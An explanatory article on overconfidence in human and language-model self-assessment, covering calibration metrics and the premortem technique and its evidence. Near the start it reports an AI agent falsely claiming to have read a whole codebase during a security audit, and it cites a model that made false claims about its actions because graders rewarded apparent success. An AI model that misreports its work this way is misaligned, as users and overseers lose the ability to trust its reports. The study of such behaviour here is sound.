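# Premortems and Considering the Opposite as Remedies for Overconfident Self-Assessment in People and Language Models

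## Overconfidence about one's own work and how it is measured

People often have to judge whether their answers are right, their plans will succeed or their finished work is sound. So do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These self-assessments tend to be too favourable. People and models are overconfident when their average stated confidence is higher than their success rate. Two remedies ask them to argue against their favourable judgment. In a premortem, planners suppose that their plan has already failed and write down why. Considering the opposite means deliberately thinking of reasons why one's current judgment may be wrong.

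In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave file-review jobs to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and logged every file each agent opened. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 audited the code of a billing service in which the researchers had planted four defects. One exposed customers' full card numbers, and another left partners' bank details unencrypted. The agent told its user "I read the full service source", roughly 2,300 lines across about 100 files. It had opened 41 of the 100, and its report mentioned none of the four defects. Strictly speaking, this is a false account of work done rather than an overconfident judgment, since the agent had the log of opened files in its context and nobody asked it how likely the audit was to be sound. But the effect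 on the user is the same, because both lead the user to trust the audit more than they should.

In a premortem on this audit, the auditor would suppose, before reading any files, that card numbers leak next month through a hole the audit missed, and explain how that happened. To consider the opposite, the auditor would finish the audit and then give reasons why the clean report might be wrong. With either technique, a useful reply would mention the 59 unread files rather than observe that no audit can catch everything. The value of both techniques depends on how often they prompt useful replies.

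### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz answers right but got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that she had the best score in a class where half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to give a range for some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. People's ranges contain it less than half the time.

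Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision need not occur together. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, imagine someone who feels certain of having scored below 60% on an exam and come last, but who in fact got 75% and sat near the class average. That person has underestimated their score and underplaced themselves, but is still highly overprecise.

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Prims and Moore had 183 people guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs and then estimate how many of their guesses were close enough to count. When "close enough" meant within 3 pounds, people overestimated their score by about 1.3 points out of ten. When it meant within 40 pounds, they underestimated it by about 1.9.

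Moore and Healy's explanation of it needs no vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has a gut feeling *y* about the score, and had some expectation *m* beforehand. Since gut feelings are noisy, the sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = α·m + (1 − α)·y

where α is between 0 and 1, and larger the noisier the feeling. A person who expected 5 and really scored 2 will on average guess something in between, perhaps 3, and so overestimate. After an easy quiz the same rule produces an underestimate. Finding that people are overconfident on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that they flatter themselves.

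Studies of premortems, of considering the opposite and of language models mostly measure confidence in a single item, such as how likely an answer is to be right or a plan is to work. Moore and Healy point out that such measurements cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. For example, if people are asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, those who are too sure they answered correctly are also too sure of the fact itself. Neither remedy directly addresses overplacement, which is a separate problem.

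### Where inflated self-assessment comes from

Noise explains part of the gap. Two other causes deserve more attention from anyone trying to fix it, and they need different remedies.

One cause of overconfidence is a one-sided search for evidence. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, give the example of a relative who offers you a share in an online business. You remember the famous companies that began in a garage but not the ones that folded, because you never heard of them, and you don't think of the low base rate (the share of such businesses that succeed). They call the general problem narrow thinking. In one experiment they describe, business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship, then ticked the items that mattered to them on a master list of other people's objectives. The average student ticked about 15 items,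 but had thought of only half of them unaided. People also read ambiguous information in favour of the option they already lean towards. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff traced overconfidence to this kind of one-sidedness and tested the idea by asking people for reasons against their own answers.

The other possible explanation is that people have a stake in the result. A manager whose promotion depends on a project has reason to rate it well, whatever comes to mind about it. Other people's stakes matter too. Prims and Moore note that those around us often want us to think them intelligent and likable, and that they can achieve this by praising us and agreeing with what we already believe.

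A model has no promotion to win, and the nearest equivalent is the reward it gets in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that only looks finished, because the grader cannot tell the difference. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. There is more direct evidence that authorship matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in one condition as the model's own reply and in the other as something the user had written. On a broad knowledge test, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the "own"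 answer, depending on how the researchers elicited it. It is doubtful that this gap shows the model has a stake in its answer. It might be a habit from training, in which the assistant's side of the conversation is normally right.

Premortems and considering the opposite mainly change what an assessor thinks of, and leave the assessor's incentives unchanged. An assessor with a strong enough stake, or a model with the equivalent habit, can list good objections and then carry on as before. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, which raised many of the faults that human experts later found, and their self-review never recommended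 acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

### Calibration and discrimination

To tell whether a remedy works, researchers need to measure calibration and discrimination separately, because an assessor can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the claims a well-calibrated assessor makes with 80% confidence come true. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the cases that succeed than to those that fail.

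Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches success rate. The researcher sorts judgments into groups of similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Because only the order matters, subtracting twenty points from every estimate does not change AUROC.

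The Brier score responds to both virtues. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, fᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if that case succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better.

Some assessors state nearly the same confidence in every answer, so their confidence gives little indication of which answers are wrong. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, twelve factual questions. The model got four wrong, yet stated 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other. A system that called in a human whenever confidence fell below 80% would never have called one. This was a small exploratory test, and the same model's confidence tracked its accuracy moderately well on a different set of 24 questions, so the failure depends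 on the task as well as the model.

### One hundred jobs

Suppose an assessor must judge 100 jobs, of which 40 will succeed, a base rate of 40%. At first the assessor gives every job an 80% chance of success. After an exercise in self-doubt, the average estimate falls to 60%. That average could come about in two different ways.

| What the assessor says | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
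|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 80% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 60% every time | 60% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 75% for the successes, 50% for the failures | 60% | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.175 |
| 40% every time | 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Lowering confidence from 80% to 60% on every job is a uniform shift. Confidence falls equally for successes and failures, so the change doesn't help tell them apart. The Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.28, and a researcher who looked only at that score, or only at average confidence, would report a success. But someone who knew nothing about the individual jobs and quoted the base rate for each would score 0.24, which is better.

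The assessor who drops to 75% on the jobs that succeed and 50% on those that fail has made an informative shift, meaning that confidence falls more for the jobs that fail. Average confidence is again 60%, but the Brier score is 0.175. ECE is as bad as it was at the start, because every job rated at 75% succeeded and every job rated at 50% failed. This exercise was useful, yet its ECE is worse than that of the useless one.

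A decomposition of the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains the pattern. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting cases into groups with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Someone who gives every job the same estimate gets no credit for sorting, and their penalty is the squared distance between that estimate and 40%, which is 0.16 at 80%, 0.04 at 60% and zero at 40%. Lowering every estimate can reduce only the penalty, so their score can't fall below 0.24 unless they can also tell which jobs are more likely to succeed.

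Miscalibration is also the easier fault to fix, because stated probabilities can be corrected afterwards with a formula fitted to past outcomes, which is called recalibration. Anyone with a record of this assessor's estimates and outcomes could learn to read 75% as "will succeed" and 50% as "will fail". If an assessor says 60% every time, recalibration can recover only the base rate.

Real assessors separate successes from failures less cleanly. If this one gives 75% to 30 of the 40 successes but also to 15 of the 60 failures, and 50% to everything else, its AUROC is a respectable 0.75. Its Brier score is 0.24, about the same as predicting the 40% base rate every time. Recalibration on similar past jobs would lower that to about 0.18. A doubting exercise can therefore add real information without beating the base rate on the raw Brier score, which is a reason to report discrimination separately.

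The same arithmetic applies to the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose, which is to show a model its own answer as if the user had written it. This improved both ECE and Brier score. But the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, so only 25% of the options were right. Since confidence was well above that rate, a general fall in confidence would improve both scores.

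### How overconfident language models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study with a preregistered analysis plan, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average, they stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

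The average obscures a hard-easy effect much like the human one. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence but got 36% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which the models found easy, all but the smallest were underconfident; o3 stated 76% confidence on the reading questions and got 98% right. These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only difficulty varied. A model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from official life tables. The models averaged 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6% with a one-year margin, and 80.5% against 92.0% with a twenty-year margin. Some models had probably been trained on the life tables, but the pattern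 remained when the researchers kept only responses that showed no sign of this.

A uniform shift would do little to help such an assessor. Subtracting nine points from every answer would correct the overall average, but it would increase the shortfall on the twenty-year questions from 11.5 points to 20.5 and leave the one-year estimates far too high.

On the lifespan questions, the correlation between a model's confidence and the true odds averaged 0.94 for the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. Michael and colleagues see a parallel with people, who also benefit from reflecting on why they might be wrong. This is a conjecture, because the two groups of models differ in many ways besides reflection and the researchers didn't ask any model to argue against itself.

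The lifespan task also makes its difficulty unusually easy to see, because the margin is given in the question. Results are poorer when a model has to judge difficulty for itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports a correlation of only −0.185 between models' difficulty ratings and their accuracy. The models recognised the hardest problems as hard, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their accuracy. Adding a red herring reduced accuracy most on problems the models had rated easy.

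## How to run a premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams about to start a project, because people who see a flaw in a plan often keep quiet about it in planning meetings. Patty McDermott of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, saw him demonstrate the problem at a class on the method in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the day's agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. He then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, and hands shot up, including McDermott's.

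One-sided thinking is therefore only part of what Klein was trying to correct. Team members already have some of the objections in mind but haven't voiced them. A premortem can improve the plan by bringing these out, even if it changes nobody's private opinion of it.

### Klein's procedure

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a short article for managers, sets out the steps. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout drawn from his 2003 book, gives more detail and some timings.

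The leader or another senior member of the project first briefs everyone on the plan. People who only partly understand the plan can offer only generic reasons for its failure. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). It recommends that the briefing also cover the plant's first period of operation, since some flaws appear only once the finished plant is working. It also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

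Next the leader announces that the project has failed badly. In the Weather Service's version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so complete that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball doesn't show the cause, so the team has to supply it. The announcement is meant to stop people defending the plan. When people ask themselves what might go wrong, they usually still assume that the plan will work, and anyone who raises a serious objection seems disloyal. Once the leader has declared the failure, nobody needs to argue that the plan is bad. Klein gives another reason in McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions* (2010), an interview with him and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People in a planning meeting usually show how clever they are by producing a good plan, whereas in a premortem they do it by finding a cause of failure that nobody else has thought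 of. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein credits it to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Each person then silently writes down reasons for the failure. Klein allows two or three minutes. At Savannah River the writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. Writing silently keeps the most talkative person from deciding what everyone thinks about. Kahneman illustrates this with an experiment in which people guess the number of coins in a jar. If they guess separately, the average guess gets more accurate as more people take part, but if they hear each other, earlier guesses influence later ones and they tend to make the same mistake.

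Team members take turns reading out one reason that nobody has given yet, starting with the project manager, until the lists run out. EFCOG points out that if the first speaker read out a whole list, it might contain everything the next person had written. Because everyone has already written down their reasons, the manager is less likely to sway their views by going first, but can still influence how frankly they read them out. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company where the project leader went first to show that the meeting was for honest disclosure. A leader who wants that effect should probably choose an uncomfortable reason, such as one of their own decisions, over a safe one about the market.

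Finally, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. The Weather Service recommends dealing with the two or three most serious items immediately and holding another meeting for the rest. A rule like this is necessary because the Savannah River sessions produced 32 risks on average and as many as 60. EFCOG's quick method gives each person three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. The team reviews the list again every three or four months so that members recognise early signs of trouble.

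Klein's two main examples both concern facts that somebody already knew. One team was preparing software to help military planners run air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick answers. The algorithm's developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In the other case, a senior executive wrote that a research project had failed because there was no time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The inventor of a method naturally remembers its successes, so these stories are poor evidence of how often it works, but they show that a useful reason for failure is specific to the project and something the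 team can act on.

### Choices that change the exercise

Sources disagree about when to hold a premortem. EFCOG favours an early session, since people feel less guilty about naming risks before colleagues have committed themselves, though the team must know enough about the plan to criticise it. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem* adds that teams close to a deadline avoid hard truths. John Huston, who manages a fund that invests in start-ups, says in FM magazine's *The premortem* (2012) that he waits until his team is three-quarters of the way through investigating a company, partly to avoid insulting its managers. In McKinsey's *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, the strategy professor Dan Lovallo puts the exercise after the decision to go ahead, because he thinks its purpose is to reduce risks and that people have different incentives when the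 project itself is not in question.

The right timing depends on what the team wants. Lovallo's timing suits a team that wants to repair a plan, because nobody's project is under threat. But a team that wants to know whether its confidence is justified needs to find out while it can still say no. Huston's investors are in that position, so they need to hold the session before they invest.

A person doing a premortem alone has no colleagues to offend, so the protection against politeness is irrelevant and only the search for reasons remains. Gandhi (2021) studied a solo version in which people made a prediction or set a goal, imagined it had gone wrong, wrote at least two reasons why, had a chance to act on them, and reported their confidence. Klein's procedure does not include an estimate of the chance of success. Adding one before and after the exercise takes a minute, and without it a team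 cannot tell later whether its doubts matched the outcome.

The leader must also decide how much of the failure to describe. Klein specifies that the failure is total but doesn't name a cause, since that would tell people where to look. It helps to specify the kind of failure. Lovallo describes a company that built two expensive plants with untried technology. He thinks its managers might have built a pilot plant first if they had imagined the technology failing and the company scrapping its investment. His colleague Tim Koller recommends considering customers, investors and the public as well as cost.

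Some variants also collect reasons in favor of the plan. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reproduces one in which half the team explains an imagined disaster, the other half explains an imagined triumph, and the planners use both lists. Klein now teaches a "Double-Barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing, according to *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course from his company, ShadowBox. This is a sensible addition, because an ordinary premortem produces only reasons against acting.

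### Secrecy and caution in defence planning

Deciding whether to keep a written record of a premortem is harder than it looks. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) gives the clearest account of the difficulty, drawn from US defence policy. Miller and Rosenblum report using the method many times on military strategies and plans. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led a red team, a group of outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan, that reviewed about two dozen military concepts. They report that the team learned something new from the premortem every time.

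They also ran a quick premortem on the idea of holding premortems in government and identified three dangers. Officials who oppose a strategy could take the list to the defence secretary as proof that the strategy is flawed. Someone could leak the results, or just the fact that the session took place, to the press or Congress. And participants could, deliberately or not, use the exercise to weaken or delay the strategy in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They note that a very low-risk plan "may also have little or no upside".

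They have responded by holding the session quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This guards against opponents and leaks, but it leaves the team with no list to reread four months later, and nobody can check which of the imagined failures came true. A trusted group may also leave out the people with awkward objections. Secrecy also does little to keep the plan from being watered down, because a private group can be as timid as a public one. Susan Lesser, a consultant who has facilitated many premortems, told FM magazine that the facilitator must understand that a worthwhile project has to go forward, and that the aim is to carry it out with the risks in view. That helps, but the team also needs to compare the benefit of each fix with the harm it does to the plan.

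### A small plan from start to finish

Suppose a charity with four staff plans to move its 6,000 donor records to new software over the first weekend of November. The staff will export the old records on Friday, import them on Saturday and check a sample on Sunday. On 1 December they will use the new software to send letters for the Christmas appeal, which brings in almost half the year's income.

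The director explains all this and asks everyone to privately write down the chance that the letters will go to the right people on time. The average is 85%. Then the director announces that it is mid-January, the appeal has raised half of last year's total, and the staff have gone back to the old software. Everyone writes for three minutes. The director reads first: "I chose November to get the supplier's discount and never asked whether we had time for a trial." The bookkeeper's first reason is "problems with the data".

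That reason would apply to any transfer of records, and nobody can act on it. The director asks which records went wrong and who noticed. After some thought, the bookkeeper says the donors noticed. The old software has no field for people who give monthly, so for years the bookkeeper has typed "monthly" in the notes box. The import will skip the notes, so in December 900 monthly donors will get a letter saying the organization is sorry they stopped giving.

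Before discussing any remedy, the staff estimate the current plan's chance of success again. The average is now 55%. Then they change the plan. By 10 October the bookkeeper will copy the monthly givers into a separate column, and on 20 October the fundraiser will import 50 of them as a trial. If the import loses the labels and the staff cannot fix this by the end of the month, they will send the appeal from the old software and move the records in January. They estimate that the revised plan has an 80% chance of success.

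The middle estimate, 55%, is easy to leave out, but it shows that the staff lost faith in one plan before replacing it with a better one. With only the first and last estimates, 85% and 80%, the exercise would seem to have changed almost nothing. The staff cannot tell whether 55% was right, because one plan has only one outcome. They would need estimates and results from many plans, as in the example of the hundred jobs.

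The volunteer coordinator's reason was "not enough time". The coordinator could not name a task that had overrun when asked, so the director left the reason off the list. It may have been true, but it didn't identify anything the staff could change.

### How organisations misuse it

Investors' use of the method troubled Klein enough that he co-wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street* (2019) with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who became finance professors. The paper remained unpublished, but Klein discusses the method and its shortcomings in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast for investors. Other practitioners have described several ways organisations waste the exercise.

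Some teams hold the premortem when it is too late to change anything. Lovallo's timing is defensible because the team can still alter the budget, schedule and design. If the leaders have already fixed those, the session can only serve as evidence that they consulted people. Kahneman expected even a well-run premortem to change the details of a plan but rarely to stop it. He also remarked that leaders are interested in his ideas for better decisions but don't want to apply them, because they dislike having their judgment questioned. He made an exception for this idea, saying "People just love the premortem." Perhaps they love it partly because it so rarely threatens the decision.

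Perhaps more often, the team produces reasons that nobody acts on. Stefan Wolpers (2025), in *When Leadership Blocks Your Pre-Mortem*, says that the same five entries often appear in the risk register of every project in an organisation: "scope creep", "resource constraints", "stakeholder alignment", "technical complexity" and "timeline pressure". These entries are true but useless, and a premortem can easily produce more like them, so McDermott tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management". Wolpers has the team ask what the failure would look like, what early warnings they would see and what they can do this week to prevent it.

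A reason that keeps coming up can still be useful if it raises questions whose answers can differ from one company to the next. Huston's investors regularly imagine that a start-up fails because its chief executive dies. The fund already makes each company insure the chief executive's life for $1 million, and the premortem leads the team to ask whether that is enough for this company and whether anyone could replace this person.

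Finally, a team can agree on a good list of problems without making anyone responsible for them. Each member assumes that someone else will deal with the laptop problem. McDermott's remedy is to have everyone write for two more minutes, answering the question "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?" In *How to Conduct a Pre-Mortem*, a guide from the investment firm Permanent Equity, the project lead afterwards assigns each solution and its deadline. Anonymity makes follow-up harder. In the variant described in Law Department Management Blog's *Conduct a “premortem” at the start of a major project*, everyone hands in their reasons and one person reads them all out. This protects people who fear their boss, but the leader can no longer ask whoever wrote "problems with the data" which data they meant.

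## What premortems change in confidence, plans and blame

Klein's stories about the laptop algorithm and the forgotten review cannot show how often a premortem helps. Measuring that requires experiments, and there are surprisingly few. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, described the method and wrote that they could find no empirical evidence that it works. They had missed at least one experiment, which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins presented in 2010 at a conference on crisis response. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, a business-school project, counted 278,000 Google results for the premortem, but five studies covered most of the research since Klein's 2007 article.

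Some researchers asked people how confident they were in a plan, others counted or graded the reasons people gave, and very few checked whether people did better afterward.

### Where the 30% comes from

The most widely repeated figure about the premortem, a 30% gain, misquotes a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which Klein credits with the idea of prospective hindsight. They asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was certain or only possible and whether it lay in the past or the future. Certainty mattered more. People who took the event as certain gave longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes. Jason Collins, who reviews the evidence in an online chapter on the premortem, puts the gain at about 30% more reasons and adds that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were.

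Klein turned this into a claim about accuracy when he wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Later writers changed the claim further. EFCOG told nuclear contractors that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study at an American community health centre, describes the figure as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education says that people who do a premortem have "a 30% chance" of identifying outcomes correctly, which mistakes a 30% improvement for a 30% probability.

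The mistake does little harm in the health centre, where the researchers only wanted staff to suggest ways a stop-smoking programme might fail, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether premortems make people doubt the right things. Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found the real cause or may have added three more entries like "scope creep", and the 1989 result does not distinguish between these cases.

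In Klein's script, the crystal ball and the future date are probably less important than the flat statement that the project has failed. A leader who finds it embarrassing to pretend to look into the future could skip that part and say, "Take it as certain that this fails. Why?"

### How far confidence falls

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned each student to do a premortem, list pros and cons, list only cons, critique the plan, or serve as a control. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone.

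The comparison with the cons-only group is useful because both groups thought only about what was wrong with the plan, while the premortem also presented its failure as certain. The researchers credit the premortem's effect to that certainty combined with the focus on reasons. But a student who has just heard from the experimenter that the plan failed may take this as a hint about how confident she should say she is that it will work. Her confidence would then fall even if her reasons were no better than anybody else's. Average confidence cannot show which explanation is correct.

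The students then proposed solutions, and their confidence rose again. It rose most in the premortem group, where it had fallen furthest and so had the most room to recover. Confidence also fell and recovered among the staff of the charity moving its donor records, but they were going to carry out their revised plan, whereas nobody would try the students' fixes.

Ten years later, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott ran a smaller version with a more familiar plan, reported in the conference poster *Premortem* (2020). They told 53 students to imagine an email from the university's IT department saying that there was a possible security breach and that everyone had five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. Some then imagined that it had failed completely and explained why. Others did a "promortem",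 imagining complete success and explaining it, while a control group did an unrelated task. All of them rated the plan again before suggesting improvements.

Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024). Keysor and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. Only the premortem group differed from the control group, so imagining success did not measurably raise confidence. Students' ratings of how well they understood the plan followed a similar pattern, though less clearly (p = 0.077). Explaining a failure may show people gaps in their understanding of a plan, but this result is too weak to rely on.

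In a second experiment with 43 other students, Keysor and colleagues compared people who did a premortem alone with people who did one in a group. They expected groups to lose more confidence but found no significant difference, and they took this as a sign that working in a group does no harm. However, with about 21 people on each side, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was as large as the whole effect of the premortem in the first experiment. It is therefore still unclear whether a person working alone gets as much from the exercise as a team does. The experiment also couldn't test whether a premortem gets team members to voice concerns they had been keeping to themselves, which is what Klein most wanted from a team, because the students had no reason to keep quiet about the weaknesses of an imaginary password email.

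### Better lists and better plans

In the most careful study of what premortems produce, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry into teams of four to six. They trained 51 participants in the premortem and 50 in ordinary brainstorming. Every team then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to list the risks and recommend changes.

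A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness, and a score above 70 on both counted as "quality". The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming its "black swans", the rare and damaging problems that the actual planners had missed.

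That last comparison comes closer than anything else in this literature to testing whether a premortem finds the right reasons. But all the teams worked on one project, and 101 people in teams of four to six make at most 25 teams, so a couple of unusually perceptive teams could have changed the result. The scoring also rewarded creativity, so an obvious risk, such as a late delivery from a supplier, could score high on plausibility and still not count, though obvious risks probably cause more projects to fail than strange ones. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, finds the premortem superior to brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it was not superior in the others.

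Dickinson reports a similar result from a quite different field, auditing. In an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) with 111 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, a premortem led to more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

Hardly anyone has measured whether work goes better after a premortem. *Premortem light* (2016) did so in an experiment at Michigan Technological University, where 48 members of the officer training corps worked in small teams on six outdoor challenges that were new to them. Each team used a shortened premortem for three challenges and its normal way of checking a plan for the other three, so differences in ability between teams could not favor either method. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and the course took no longer overall.

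This is encouraging because errors on an obstacle course measure performance rather than opinion. But a field challenge lasts minutes. The team carries out its plan immediately after imagining the failure, while the reasons are still fresh, and nobody's budget or reputation is at stake. A company that holds a premortem in March for a product due in November could forget the reasons it listed during the eight months in between.

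Later experiments at the same university leave it unclear whether a premortem needs the premise of certain failure. They compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, in which people consider how badly a plan could go. Among 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two exercises produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people who met face to face to discuss a complicated plan they did not know, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons. One possible explanation for the difference in number is that people who know a plan well can find its weak points with almost any prompt, whereas people new to it need a stronger one. The two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this.

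The largest body of evidence from real projects is EFCOG's review of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, in which teams identified 1,232 risks. A session took about three hours, and in the part spent finding risks, the team identified, checked and wrote down one every three and a half minutes. After the premortem, project teams normally go through the work element by element, from design to start-up, looking for anything they missed. Of 425 risks on the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortem.

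EFCOG takes this as evidence that the premortem is far more efficient than other techniques. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the premortem always came first, and whichever method goes first gets credit for the risks that either would find. A fair test would have reversed the order on half of the projects. EFCOG also says that both methods found much the same mix of serious and minor risks. Its two charts give exactly the same four percentages for each method (6% for events beyond anyone's control, 13% high, 41% moderate and 40% low), which looks like a copying mistake. More important, EFCOG did not report which of the risks later occurred. After almost eight years of sessions, Savannah River must have had projects far enough along to compare the lists with what went wrong.

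In the review, the second method still found a quarter of the registered risks. A team that stops after a premortem will miss some risks, so EFCOG advises that a premortem should never be a project's only risk assessment.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. Early in the year, each team rated its design, held a premortem and revised the plan. On average, a team came up with 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them or reduce their impact. Because the study had no comparison teams, we can't tell how many of these remedies the developers would have found during the year without a premortem.

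Dickinson proposes a second session halfway through a project, a "midmortem". The idea rests on a 1988 field study by Gersick, who followed eight task forces. Each kept the routine it set at its first meeting until about the midpoint, then changed how it worked and was hard to influence after that. If Gersick is right, the halfway point is a good time to return to the list of imagined failures. The evidence for the midmortem itself is the opinions of 14 executive MBA students.

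### Blaming bad luck

The experiments so far asked people to judge somebody else's plan or a team's. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, asked people about their own predictions and goals, where the failure is in their own judgment or effort. Their three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in all, making this by far the largest test of the method.

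In the first study, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results, and in the second, 708 made predictions for fantasy football, a game in which players score points from the performance of real athletes. Participants in both studies could earn money from their results. In the third, 615 people set themselves a health goal, without payment. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams. In each study, some participants did a premortem, and others did a "preparade", in which they imagined that things had gone well and explained why. A third group either did a "preflection", in which they considered the outcome with no hint of whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

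Confidence was lower after the premortem, especially compared with the preparade. This agrees with the student experiments and extends their finding to people with money at stake. The preparade may have caused some of the gap by raising confidence, although imagining success made no measurable difference in Keysor and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers then coded each reason as within the person's control, like skill or effort, or outside it, like the weather or bad luck. People who did a premortem blamed outside causes more. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit ourselves for our successes and blame circumstances for our failures. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the premortem reduces one bias but magnifies this one.

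Blaming outside causes is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. Injuries and lucky shots can decide basketball games, so someone who blames them for a failed prediction may be right. Outside causes are a less convincing explanation for missing a health goal. A person who imagines having given up running by March and blames a cold winter has not asked why the plan depended on good weather.

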